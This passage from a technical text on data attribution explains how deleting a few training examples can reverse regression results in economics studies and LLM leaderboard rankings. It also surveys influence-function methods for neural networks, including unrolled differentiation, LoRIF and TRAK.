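Recent work on language models mostly measures how much a model stores, because training thousands of large models on random subsets is too expensive. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. On random strings, which contain nothing to generalise from, the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, they memorised until they reached that capacity, and as the datasets grew further they stored less about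 individual examples and relied more on general patterns. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore hold about 675 megabytes, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per word for a training set of a trillion words.

A model can have an average this low and still have memorised particular texts extensively. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that the largest models tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Popular books appear many times on the internet, in whole or in quotation, so deleting one copy from the training data might change very little. A model's ability to recite a text therefore does not show that any single record has a high memorisation score.

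## Removing the most damaging small set of examples

Worst-case removal means deleting the set of k examples whose removal changes the fitted model most. The change can be in one coefficient, one prediction or the gap between two scores. Analysts often look instead for the smallest number of deletions that overturns a conclusion, for instance by changing the sign of an estimated effect.

Leave-one-out effects can miss such a set completely. Suppose a clerk enters the last of the five points from the earlier regression, (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (10,0), twice. The least-squares slope is then −0.25. Deleting both copies of (10,0) raises it to 1, but deleting one raises it only to −0.20 because the other still pulls the line down, an effect statisticians call masking. Deleting (1,1) changes the slope more than any other single deletion, lowering it to −0.38, so an analyst who checked the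 points one at a time would suspect the wrong record.

### Sorting instead of searching

Refitting the model once for each possible set of removed examples is impractical even for small datasets. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that trying every way to delete four of 400 examples would take more than 33 years at one second per refit.

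Their approximate method predicts the change in the quantity of interest by adding up influence-function estimates for single examples. A sum of k estimates is largest when it contains the k largest ones, so the analyst only has to sort the examples by their estimates and take the top k. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe this additivity, which the Newton step lacks, as crucial for some applications.

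The analyst then deletes the chosen examples and refits the model. If the conclusion reverses, removing those examples is enough to reverse it, however crude the approximation used to choose them. If it doesn't, some other set of the same size might still reverse it. The whole procedure requires the original fit, n quick calculations, a sort and one more fit.

The quantity of interest can be something other than a coefficient, such as one end of a confidence interval. The analyst uses the lower end of an effect's 95% confidence interval to find deletions that make a positive effect statistically insignificant, and the upper end to find deletions that make the effect significantly negative.

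### Reversals in published economics

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known randomised trials. One tested whether access to microcredit, meaning small loans to poor borrowers, raised household business profits in Mexico. Among 16,561 households, the estimated effect was a loss of $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Deleting one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Deleting 15 produced a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which would ordinarily count as statistically significant.

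The Mexican estimate was insignificant to begin with, but the Oregon Medicaid study had much stronger results. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A year later, lottery winners did better on seven self-reported measures of health, and most of the p-values were well below 0.01. For six of the seven measures, deleting less than 1% of the respondents reversed the sign of the lottery's effect. For one of them, deleting 11 people made the effect insignificant.

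| Trial and outcome | Original estimate (standard error) | Deleted to reverse the sign | Estimate after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 household (0.01%) | 0.40 (3.19) |
| Microcredit in Ethiopia, profit | 7.29 (7.89) | 1 household (0.03%) | −0.05 (2.51) |
| Microcredit in Mongolia, profit | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 households (1.66%) | 0.02 (0.18) |
| Oregon Medicaid, days of unimpaired activity | 0.38 (0.16) | 74 people (0.34%) | −0.01 (0.16) |
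| Oregon Medicaid, health not poor | 0.029 (0.005) | 156 people (0.67%) | −0.001 (0.005) |

Of the seven microcredit trials, Mexico's was the largest and Mongolia's the smallest, yet Mexico's result was far easier to reverse by removing examples, so a large sample evidently does not protect against this sensitivity.

### Why more data does not help

Deleting the largest 1% of a set of normally distributed numbers lowers their mean by about 0.027 standard deviations, whether there are ten thousand numbers or a million. But the standard error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with a million numbers it is 0.001 standard deviations. A mean of 0.02 standard deviations would then be 20 standard errors above zero, and deleting the largest 1% would still make it negative.

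Broderick and colleagues extend this argument to regression and other smooth estimators. They define the noise as the standard error multiplied by √n, which settles to a constant as n grows. The sorting method predicts that deleting a fraction α of the data can change the estimated effect by at most the noise multiplied by a factor that depends on α and on the distribution of the influence estimates. For α = 1%, this factor is about 0.027 if the distribution is normal, and at most √(α(1 − α)), or about 0.1, for any distribution. The method therefore predicts a reversal whenever the estimated effect divided by the noise is below the factor. This can happen even with a correct model and no unusual records, if the effect is small compared with the variation between people.

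The formula also gives a rough benchmark for how many deletions it would take to reverse a result in an unremarkable dataset, meaning one with normally distributed influence estimates. For a result like the one on days of unimpaired activity in Oregon, the benchmark is about 120 deletions. The actual number was 74, so most of that result's fragility comes from a small effect in varied data. For the Mexican trial, the benchmark is about 30 households, but removing one was enough, which points to something unusual about that household.

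### Where adding up estimates fails

With two copies of (10,0) in the small regression, the influence function predicts that deleting either copy or (4,4) raises the slope by exactly the same amount, 0.026. The three points therefore tie in the ranking, so we can't use it to choose which two to delete. Deleting (4,4) and one copy of (10,0) leaves the slope at −0.20.

In 2021, Kuschnig, Zens and Cuaresma proposed a greedy refinement that deletes the most damaging example, recalculates the effects of the rest, and repeats. This solves the problem when there are two copies of (10,0). With three copies, it deletes (4,4), (3,3) and (2,2) in turn, because at each stage deleting one of these raises the slope more than deleting one copy of (10,0). The remaining data are (1,1) and three copies of (10,0), and the line through them slopes downwards as long as both locations have a point. The greedy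 method never finds the three deletions that would have given a slope of 1.

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, found a similar failure in the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 census tracts. They estimated the effect of zoning for large residential lots on house values, controlling only for crime. The greedy method deleted 90% of the tracts before the effect disappeared. Their own algorithm deleted only 27%, which were exactly the tracts that had any such zoning. This is a somewhat degenerate way to overturn a conclusion, since the remaining tracts all have a zoning value of zero and cannot determine an effect at all. Still, the greedy method can greatly overestimate how many examples must be removed when the data combine two different populations, here the city and its suburbs. On synthetic data with the same kind of split, its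 count was up to 30 times too high.

### Certified bounds

If removing a particular set of 40 examples overturns a result, then 40 deletions are enough, but a smaller set might also overturn it. To prove that 39 deletions would fail, an analyst needs a lower bound that covers every possible set.

Moitra and Rohatgi obtain one by searching over coefficients instead of over sets. Suppose that after the deletions the coefficient of interest is zero, and guess the values of the other d − 1 coefficients. Every residual rᵢ is then a known number. The guess is the least-squares fit to the remaining data exactly when

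w₁r₁x₁ + … + wₙrₙxₙ = 0

where wᵢ is the weight on example i, from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept). These equations are linear in the weights, so linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find the weights that keep as much data as possible. Each guess gives an upper bound on the number of deletions needed. For a lower bound, the algorithm divides the space of guesses into regions where the residuals vary little and solves an approximate problem in each. Fractional weights can only reduce the amount of data that must go, so a lower bound for them also holds for whole deletions.

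In another Boston regression, which controlled for the number of rooms and access to highways, deleting 38 tracts removed the effect of zoning, and the certified lower bound was 22.4 deletions. Moitra and Rohatgi also ran regressions on all 156 ordered pairs of features. In 116 of them, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. The number of deletions needed to overturn a conclusion ranged from fewer than ten to most of the data.

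The method becomes slow with many features, because the number of regions grows roughly like nᵈ. Moitra and Rohatgi prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that the exponent in any exact algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to d. Their experiments therefore use two or three features at a time.

Freund and Hopkins worked on audits for linear regression in 2023, and in 2025 Rubinstein and Hopkins introduced ACRE, an algorithm that gives up the exact answer for speed. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, explain that ACRE computes upper and lower bounds on the largest possible change in a coefficient, with no assumptions about the data. On well-behaved data, the bounds nearly coincide when d + k√d is much smaller than n, where d is the number of features, k the number of examples removed and n the total number of examples.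 With 100 features and 10,000 examples, k must be well below 1,000. In simulations with 1,000 examples and one feature, ACRE's upper bound was at most 1.3 times a theoretical lower limit when up to 5% of examples were removed. With 200 features, the upper bound became very loose once removals reached about 3%.

### What well-behaved data can withstand

Azar and colleagues prove that least squares can be far less fragile than the economics examples suggest. They assume the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Inputs and outcomes must have light tails, meaning extreme values are at least about as rare as in a normal distribution. The inputs must vary appreciably in every direction, and d must be below a certain fraction of n. The true relationship need not be linear. Under these conditions, the largest change in the coefficients from deleting any k examples tends to zero as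 n grows, provided that k/n also tends to zero.

For a single coefficient, the change is at most a constant times

(k/n) · log(en/k)

where e is about 2.718. Deleting one example moves a coefficient by roughly its residual times its input, divided by n. When both have light tails, the k largest of these products average about log(n/k), and adding up k of them gives the formula. For n = 10,000 it equals about 0.008 when k = 10 and 0.056 when k = 100. In the diabetes dataset, a common test case with 442 patients and light-tailed measurements, the damage from greedy deletions grew with k at about this rate.

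This theorem is consistent with the finding that more data doesn't help, because that finding concerns removing a fixed percentage of the data. Azar and colleagues also prove that the worst-case change does not vanish when k is a fixed fraction of n. Their theorem rules out large changes from deleting a handful of examples from a large, well-behaved dataset. A coefficient very close to zero can still change sign, because the theorem limits only how far the coefficient moves.

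### Heavy tails and the Huber loss

If deleting a few examples moves a coefficient a long way, one of the theorem's conditions has probably failed. Azar and colleagues looked for the failed condition in a study of Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. The study estimated the programme's effect on consumption in 506 villages, separately for poor and non-poor households and for three periods. Broderick and colleagues had found that deleting three non-poor households made the estimated effect on non-poor households insignificant in either of the last two periods.

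The cause was heavy tails in household consumption. In each of the six datasets, between 19 and 56 households had consumption at least five standard deviations from the mean. The greedy method selected many of these for deletion, and the largest value it selected was 13 to 33 standard deviations above the mean. The original researchers had trimmed the data, but they cut only values above 10,000 pesos. In the last period this left a non-poor household with consumption of 7,470 pesos, when the group's mean was 217. Broderick and colleagues had cited this trimming as evidence that trimming outliers need not make a result robust.

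A standard remedy is the Huber loss, which is squared loss for small residuals and absolute loss for large ones. For a residual r and a threshold τ, it equals

r²/2 if |r| ≤ τ, and τ(|r| − τ/2) otherwise

The slope of the loss grows with the residual up to τ and then stays constant. A household 7,000 pesos from the fitted line therefore pulls on it no harder than a household at τ, just as the entry 100 pulled on the median no harder than the entry 4. Azar and colleagues refitted the six regressions with τ = 1 and ran the greedy method again.

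| Households and period | Effect, least squares | Effect, Huber | Deletions to reverse, least squares | Deletions to reverse, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, 8 | 16.5 | 14.2 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor, 9 | 28.7 | 22.1 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor, 10 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 555 | 1,145 |
| Non-poor, 8 | −5.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-poor, 9 | 23.2 | 11.2 | 21 | 124 |
| Non-poor, 10 | 21.1 | 13.4 | 26 | 162 |

Reversing the sign took about two to six times as many deletions, except in one dataset, where the original effect was insignificant. Azar and colleagues take the Huber estimates as support for the original study, since every sign agrees. The sizes agree less well, and the effect on non-poor households in period 9 falls by more than half. When outcomes are skewed, the Huber loss gives an estimate closer to the effect on a typical household than to the effect on the average. A government that wants to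 know how much total consumption rose needs the average, including the few households that spend a great deal.

The comparison also depends on the greedy method working equally well for both losses. Its counts are upper bounds, and a better search might find a smaller set in either column.

A different condition failed in the Nightlights data, which Luis Martinez used to test whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. He compared official GDP with the brightness of night-time lights in satellite images for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and estimated that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%. Deleting 110 of the 3,895 observations reverses the sign of the key coefficient. The deleted observations come disproportionately from a few countries and from the earliest and latest years. Observations from the same country in neighbouring years are highly correlated, so deleting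 them resembles deleting several copies of one record. With the Huber loss, the greedy method had to delete 170 observations to reverse the sign, about 55% more.

Heavy-tailed outcomes cannot explain every reversal. The outcome "Health not poor" in the Oregon study is yes-or-no, so it has no extreme values, yet deleting 0.67% of respondents reversed the result. The Huber loss offers little protection here. In simulations with light-tailed data, Azar and colleagues found that the worst-case change grew with k in the same way for Huber regression as for least squares.

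### What a reversed sign means

A reversal does not show that the original estimate was wrong. Unlike ordinary data loss, the search uses the outcomes to choose which examples to delete. If the Oregon researchers had lost 156 respondents at random, their estimate would typically have moved by less than a tenth of a standard error.

A reversed estimate is also poor evidence for the opposite conclusion. Deleting one household gives a Mexican estimate of a $0.40 gain with a standard error of 3.19, which is compatible with a loss, a gain or no effect. Even the statistically significant gain after 15 deletions is weak evidence, because the usual standard error formula assumes that nobody selected the data to produce the result.

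The deleted records also don't have to be errors or outliers, since the examples that support a result may look ordinary. Moitra and Rohatgi point out that an outlier can work against a conclusion, in which case deleting it strengthens the conclusion.

A reversal shows that the conclusion depends on a small part of the sample. This matters when the people a policy will affect differ from the people in the study, or when surveyors failed to reach some of the sample and those people may be atypical. If 5% of a sample is missing and deleting 0.5% reverses the result, the analyst cannot assume that the missing people would have made no difference. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep such results but to be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

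An insignificant result needs similar caution, even when it is correct. For any fixed fraction of the data, however small, deleting the right examples can make the result significant if the sample is large enough.

### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Rankings of language models raise the same problem, because they often depend on small differences between close competitors. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score θ and sets the probability that model A beats model B to

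1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Fitting the scores is a form of logistic regression, so influence estimates are easy to compute. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ranked the votes by their estimated effect on the gap between two models' scores, deleted the top few and refitted the scores. Checking a dataset of about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

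In a historical Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. In each of the two deleted votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets have the largest influence in this kind of ranking model. If a language model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss contributes a gradient of size 0.95, while a win contributes 0.05.

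| Ranking | Votes or matches | Deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
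| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. But they also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores, and MT-bench compares only six models, so its robustness could instead come from having a clearer leader. The basketball data support this second explanation. Game results don't depend on voters' judgement, yet removing 17 of more than 100,000 changes which team ranks first, so a near-tie at the top is enough to make a ranking fragile even when the individual results are reliable.

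Confidence intervals do not fully solve the problem. Chatbot Arena's operators also publish a ranking based on intervals, which can place several models in joint first place. In some arenas, Huang and colleagues found that a model alone in first place in this ranking lost that position after a small number of deletions. They confirmed every reported reversal by refitting, but their search can miss damaging sets, so the rankings that appear robust in the table may be less so.

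## Single-example effects in neural networks

Retraining a neural network without a particular training example gives a result that also depends on the random seed, unlike deleting two votes from a leaderboard and refitting the scores, which gives one definite answer.

### Several candidates for the refitted model

When a network has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the fitted model depends on where training starts. The regression on two identical thermometers is a small example. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at the nearest perfect fit, (1.5, 1.5). Adding the record with readings (10.1, 9.9) and outcome 31 moves the fit to (6.5, −3.5).

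Deleting that record again and retraining from (0, 0), a cold start, returns the coefficients to (1.5, 1.5), so the leave-one-out effect is (−5, 5). Continuing from the fitted coefficients, a warm start, changes nothing, because (6.5, −3.5) still fits the remaining records perfectly. The influence function also predicts no change, because the deleted record has a residual of zero and so its gradient is zero. Only the cold start shows what the model would have been like if the record had never existed.

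Early stopping adds another ambiguity, because the measured effect of deleting an example depends on how long the model is retrained. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 by gradient descent on half the average squared error. One step of size 0.1 from zero reaches 2.2, and training stops there. If the analyst deletes the 100 and trains to convergence, the estimate rises to 2.5, even though the 100 was pulling it upwards. The rise comes entirely from the extra training. Repeating the single step without the 100 (still dividing by five) gives 0.2, a fall of 2.

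The influence function also needs an invertible Hessian, which a network with completely flat directions does not have. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports this problem even for a toy network. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes the result. In a direction where the average loss has curvature 0.0001, damping of 0.001 reduces the estimated movement to one eleventh of its undamped size.

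### The dispute over fragile estimates

In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates for neural networks with the results of retraining. They found that agreement was often poor, and that it varied with the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay, the test example and the method of approximating the inverse Hessian.

Two years later, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues confirmed the mismatch but disputed the conclusion. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss was 0.999 for a regularised logistic regression, which satisfies the formula's convexity assumption, but 0.032 for a small neural network. They divided the difference between the estimate and the result of cold-start retraining into five parts by changing one feature of the retraining procedure at a time.

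| Part | What changes |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from the fitted parameters instead of the original starting point |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the new parameters close to the fitted ones, as damping does |
| Non-convergence gap | A new objective removes the effect of simply training for longer |
| Linearisation error | Local approximations replace the network and its loss |
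| Solver error | An iterative method approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient |

The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in every task, across image classifiers, regression networks, an autoencoder and a small language model. The two errors were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for the language model, whose training stopped after ten passes through the data. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts, as expected if it makes the loss closer to convex.

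Koh and Liang had reported that one method of approximating the inverse Hessian gave more accurate results than another. Bae and colleagues found that the difference arose because the software had used a different damping strength, λ, for each method.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining without an example. This function gives the parameters that result from cancelling one example's contribution to the loss while keeping the network's predictions and parameters close to their original values.

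Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped. The function returns the θ that minimises

(1/n) · [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − (1/n) · ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The term Dⱼ(θ) is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's output on example j has moved. Write u for the output at θ, uˢ for the output at θˢ, and L(u, yⱼ) for the loss as a function of the output. Then

Dⱼ(θ) = L(u, yⱼ) − L(uˢ, yⱼ) − ∇L(uˢ, yⱼ)ᵀ(u − uˢ)

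This divergence is the height of the loss curve above its tangent at uˢ. It is zero when the output has not changed, and it is never negative when L is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The fitted parameters θˢ therefore minimise the sum of the divergences even if they were far from any minimum of the training loss. For half the squared error, the divergence is ½(u − uˢ)², which uses the existing prediction uˢ in place of the recorded outcome yⱼ. The middle term subtracts the deleted example's loss, and the last term is the damping penalty.

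For the stopped estimate of the mean, with λ = 0, the new objective is lowest at −22.25, which is 24.45 below the stopping point of 2.2. The direction is now right because this objective leaves out the effect of further training. The influence function at the same point predicts a fall of 19.56, which is too small by the usual leverage factor of 1/(1 − 1/5). But repeating the original one-step run without the 100 lowers the estimate by only 2, so neither figure measures the effect of deleting that example from the run.

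The small network's estimates had a correlation of 0.032 with retraining and 0.974 with the new target. Bae and colleagues also compared five architectures trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Correlation with cold-start retraining | Correlation with warm-start retraining | Correlation with proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
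| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The high values in the last column show that the local approximations work well. These values are weaker evidence that the target is useful, because Bae and colleagues constructed it to differ from the influence function only through linearisation and solver error. They argue that the target serves many of the purposes people use influence functions for, such as finding mislabelled examples. It does not show how a network trained from scratch without the example would have behaved.

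The values in the cold-start column are also very uncertain. Each experiment deleted only 20 examples, one at a time, and the correlation across 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23. Random variation between training runs could therefore hide a real relationship.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation estimates what deletion would have done to the training run that actually took place. It works backwards or forwards through the sequence of updates and calculates how the final parameters depend on the weight of example i. Let r be the estimated change in the parameters from removing that example, starting at zero. If η is the step size and B the number of examples in a batch, each update changes r to

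(I − ηHₜ) r + (η/B) · gᵢ

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₜ is the Hessian of the current batch's average loss, and the last term appears only when the batch contains example i. Each use of the example therefore adds to its effect. Later updates shrink that effect in directions where the loss curves upwards, preserve it where the loss is flat, and can enlarge it where the loss curves downwards.

For the one-step estimate of the mean, the formula gives 0.1 × (0 − 100)/5 = −2, which is exactly how much the estimate changes if the step is repeated without the 100. If training continues to convergence, r approaches −15.6, which is the influence function's estimate at the true mean of 22.

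Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, prove that this agreement extends beyond convex problems. If training uses suitably shrinking steps and settles at a local minimum, then under further conditions the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function plus a possible component along completely flat directions. One condition is that the example's gradient has no component along those directions at the minimum, since otherwise the example's effect would keep growing. In an experiment with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

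This result better justifies using influence functions in networks, but only for long training runs. Unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments, and it applies to runs that stop early. It also takes more computation, because it requires Hessian calculations at every update and a separate r for each training example.

### From one model to a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, which depends on the dataset. Distributional attribution measures how deleting an example changes this distribution. Possible measures include the change in the average prediction, the change in the variance of the predictions, and the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it reflects changes in both average and spread.

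These summaries can pick out different examples. In a synthetic regression, deleting one example moved the average prediction most, while deleting another changed the distribution most. The second deletion moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. In two experiments with small networks, the researchers ranked random subsets of the training data by their effects on the average and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members in one experiment and 11% in the other, about what chance would produce.

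In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) give an example in which even the average effect is not enough to decide which record to delete. Deleting one record always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by one point in a tenth of training runs and has no effect in the rest. Both deletions therefore raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. A developer who can retrain only once has reason to delete the first record, but one who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from deleting the second.

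One definition of an example's influence is how easily someone could tell from a measurement, such as a test loss, whether training had included the example. If the measurement follows a bell curve and deleting the example shifts the curve by μ standard deviations, the best possible guess from a single run is right about 52% of the time for μ = 0.1 and 84% for μ = 2. Comparing updates that use the example with updates that do not gives an estimate of μ within one run, which avoids hundreds of retrainings. However, one run has only one set of initial weights, so it cannot directly show how the effect would differ with another set.

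Panda and colleagues also show that older influence scores depend on the order of the training data. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and swapped the positions of two images from the same class. One of the images scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

### Why a single run reveals so little

Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out effects as real but noisy. Deleting one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained models slightly, while changing the random seed can move the result of a single run from one end of that distribution to the other. A method's predictions could therefore match the average effect of every deletion perfectly and still barely correlate with the results of single runs.

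Suppose the true average effects of different deletions have standard deviation s, and seeds add independent noise with standard deviation σ. If researchers retrain m times without each example and average the results, the correlation between those averages and perfect predictions is about

s / √(s² + σ²/m)

With s equal to one tenth of σ, this correlation is 0.10 for one run per deletion, 0.58 for 50 runs and 0.89 for 400. In the experiment on concrete strength, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was similarly close to zero for individual runs. It approached 0.9 when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though they had chosen the seeds for the original and retrained models independently.

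Roger Grosse co-authored both this paper and the 2022 one, and their explanations are partly compatible. The 2022 analysis shows that influence functions estimate a more local effect than that of retraining. The later experiment shows that a near-zero correlation does not prove that an attribution method has failed to predict the effect of retraining. But its evidence for single deletions comes from unrolled differentiation on a small network, so it does not establish that the less computationally intensive methods used for large networks would do as well.

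The noise also affects how to interpret experiments that fix the seed. When Black and Fredrikson removed one man's record and kept the seed constant, 603 income predictions changed. Fixing the seed removes one source of variation, but in a nonconvex problem a tiny change to an early update can still lead training to a different solution. Some of the 603 changes might therefore have followed from almost any small disturbance, though they still matter to the people whose predictions changed. Isolating the effect of that man's record would require repeating the comparison with many seeds.

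### Leave-one-out retraining of GPT-2 small

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They took 1,024 text sequences from Wikipedia articles and chose 50 at random for deletion before calculating any attribution scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each omitted a different one of the chosen sequences, making 2,550 runs in total. They then measured the change in loss on 487 other passages, which served as queries.

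The design minimised incidental variation. Models with the same seed started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. When a sequence was missing, its batch shrank from eight sequences to seven and all later batches stayed the same. Otherwise, one deletion would have shifted every later sequence.

The researchers averaged both the measured effects and the attribution scores over the 50 seeds, then calculated the rank correlation between them for each query. LoGRA, an influence-function method that compresses gradients to make storage feasible, had a mean correlation of 0.365. Their own method, LoRIF, which compresses gradients further and can therefore keep more dimensions, reached 0.397. If the scores and effects are roughly like correlated normal variables, the methods put about 62% and 64% of pairs of deletions in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

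The correlations are real but modest, far below the rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 that Koh and colleagues found for groups in logistic regression. Noise remains even after 50 seeds, so the figures probably understate, by an unknown amount, how well the scores track the true average effects. The 95% intervals are narrow, at 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA and 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF, but they reflect only the choice of queries. A different set of 50 deletions could shift both results. The effect of deleting one sequence would also be harder to detect in a normal training corpus, which has far more than 1,024 sequences.

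Deleting groups of examples produces clearer effects. Li and colleagues used the full corpus of 232,585 sequences and, for each of ten queries, removed the sequences with the highest or lowest scores. They measured the effect on perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. With LoRIF's scores, removing the top 128 sequences raised the query's perplexity by 0.87, and removing the bottom 128 lowered it by 0.07. When they removed 1% of the corpus, perplexity rose by 2.87 for the top group and fell by 0.68 for the bottom group. Removing data also shortened training, but by the same amount in both cases, so this cannot explain the opposite effects.

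### Predicting the effect of random subsets

Researchers more often evaluate attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues popularised in 2023. It tests whether adding up the scores of individual examples predicts how a model will perform when trained on a random part of the data. In Li and colleagues' version, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half the training examples.
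2. Train five models on each subset and average their performance on a query.
3. Predict that performance by adding the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 results, and average it over queries.

Training on a random half of the data gives a much stronger signal than deleting a single example. If the effects of individual examples add up, performance varies between random halves by about √n/2 times the typical effect of one example. For 232,585 sequences, that is about 241 times as much, while the noise from seeds stays roughly the same. A few models per subset can therefore be enough, whereas measuring the effect of a single deletion would take an impractical number.

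The score is based on random subsets of the training data, whereas leave-one-out retraining deletes a single example from the full set. An example with a duplicate, like either of the two identical photographs of a rare type, can matter in random subsets even if deleting it alone changes almost nothing, so accurate leave-one-out effects would not necessarily earn a high score. The test also uses only rankings, so multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves the result unchanged, and a method can do well without correctly estimating the size of any individual effect.

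| Method | How it scores a training example | Linear datamodeling score | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Full gradients, with a structured approximation of the Hessian | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | Compressed gradients and a compressed Hessian | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | Less heavily compressed gradients, fewer dimensions | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | Similar to LoGRA, with adjustments for tracing facts | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
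| GradDot | Similarity of gradients, with no Hessian | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| RepSim | Similarity of the network's internal representations | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

These are Li and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small on the full corpus. The times exclude preparation, which took about six hours for this version of LoRIF. GradDot and LoGRA store the same compressed gradients, but GradDot leaves out the inverse Hessian, which accounts for curvature, and loses most of the predictive power as a result.

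Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the standard score tests only how well a method predicts the average effect of changing the data. They propose versions based on the variance and the Wasserstein distance. In their experiments, every method except unrolled differentiation did poorly at predicting changes in variance. A method with a good standard score may therefore still be poor at finding examples that make training more or less predictable.

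### What TRAK's approximations preserve

TRAK, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2023, is a widely used method that combines several approximations to estimate single-example effects in large networks. It replaces the network with a linear model around the fitted parameters, using each example's gradient as its input features. It then multiplies the gradients by a random matrix to reduce them from d coordinates to a much smaller number p. It applies a leave-one-out formula for linear models in this smaller space, which is essentially a Newton step with the correction for leverage. The correction makes little difference in practice, and Park and colleagues omit it. They also average over several trained models and set small scores to zero.

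Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, calculate how much error each of TRAK's core approximations introduces. They compare a query identical to the training example with one independent of the training data. The leave-one-out formula adds negligible error in both cases. Replacing the network with a linear model can cause an error as large as the effect being measured, so TRAK's scores are unreliable estimates of an effect's size, and their exact order can be wrong. Large effects still tend to receive much larger scores than small ones.

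Random projection can destroy this separation. It multiplies the score of the identical example by about p/d and the scores of unrelated examples by about √(p/d). If p is one hundredth of d, the identical example's score shrinks about a hundredfold and the unrelated examples' scores about tenfold, so a ninefold difference between them would disappear.

In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues compared the 5th percentile of effects among identical pairs with the 95th percentile among unrelated pairs. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.66 with exact retraining and fell to 1.49 with the linear approximation. After projection, it was 1.42 with 150 dimensions, 1.11 with 100 and 0.89 with 50. A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated examples outrank examples identical to the query.

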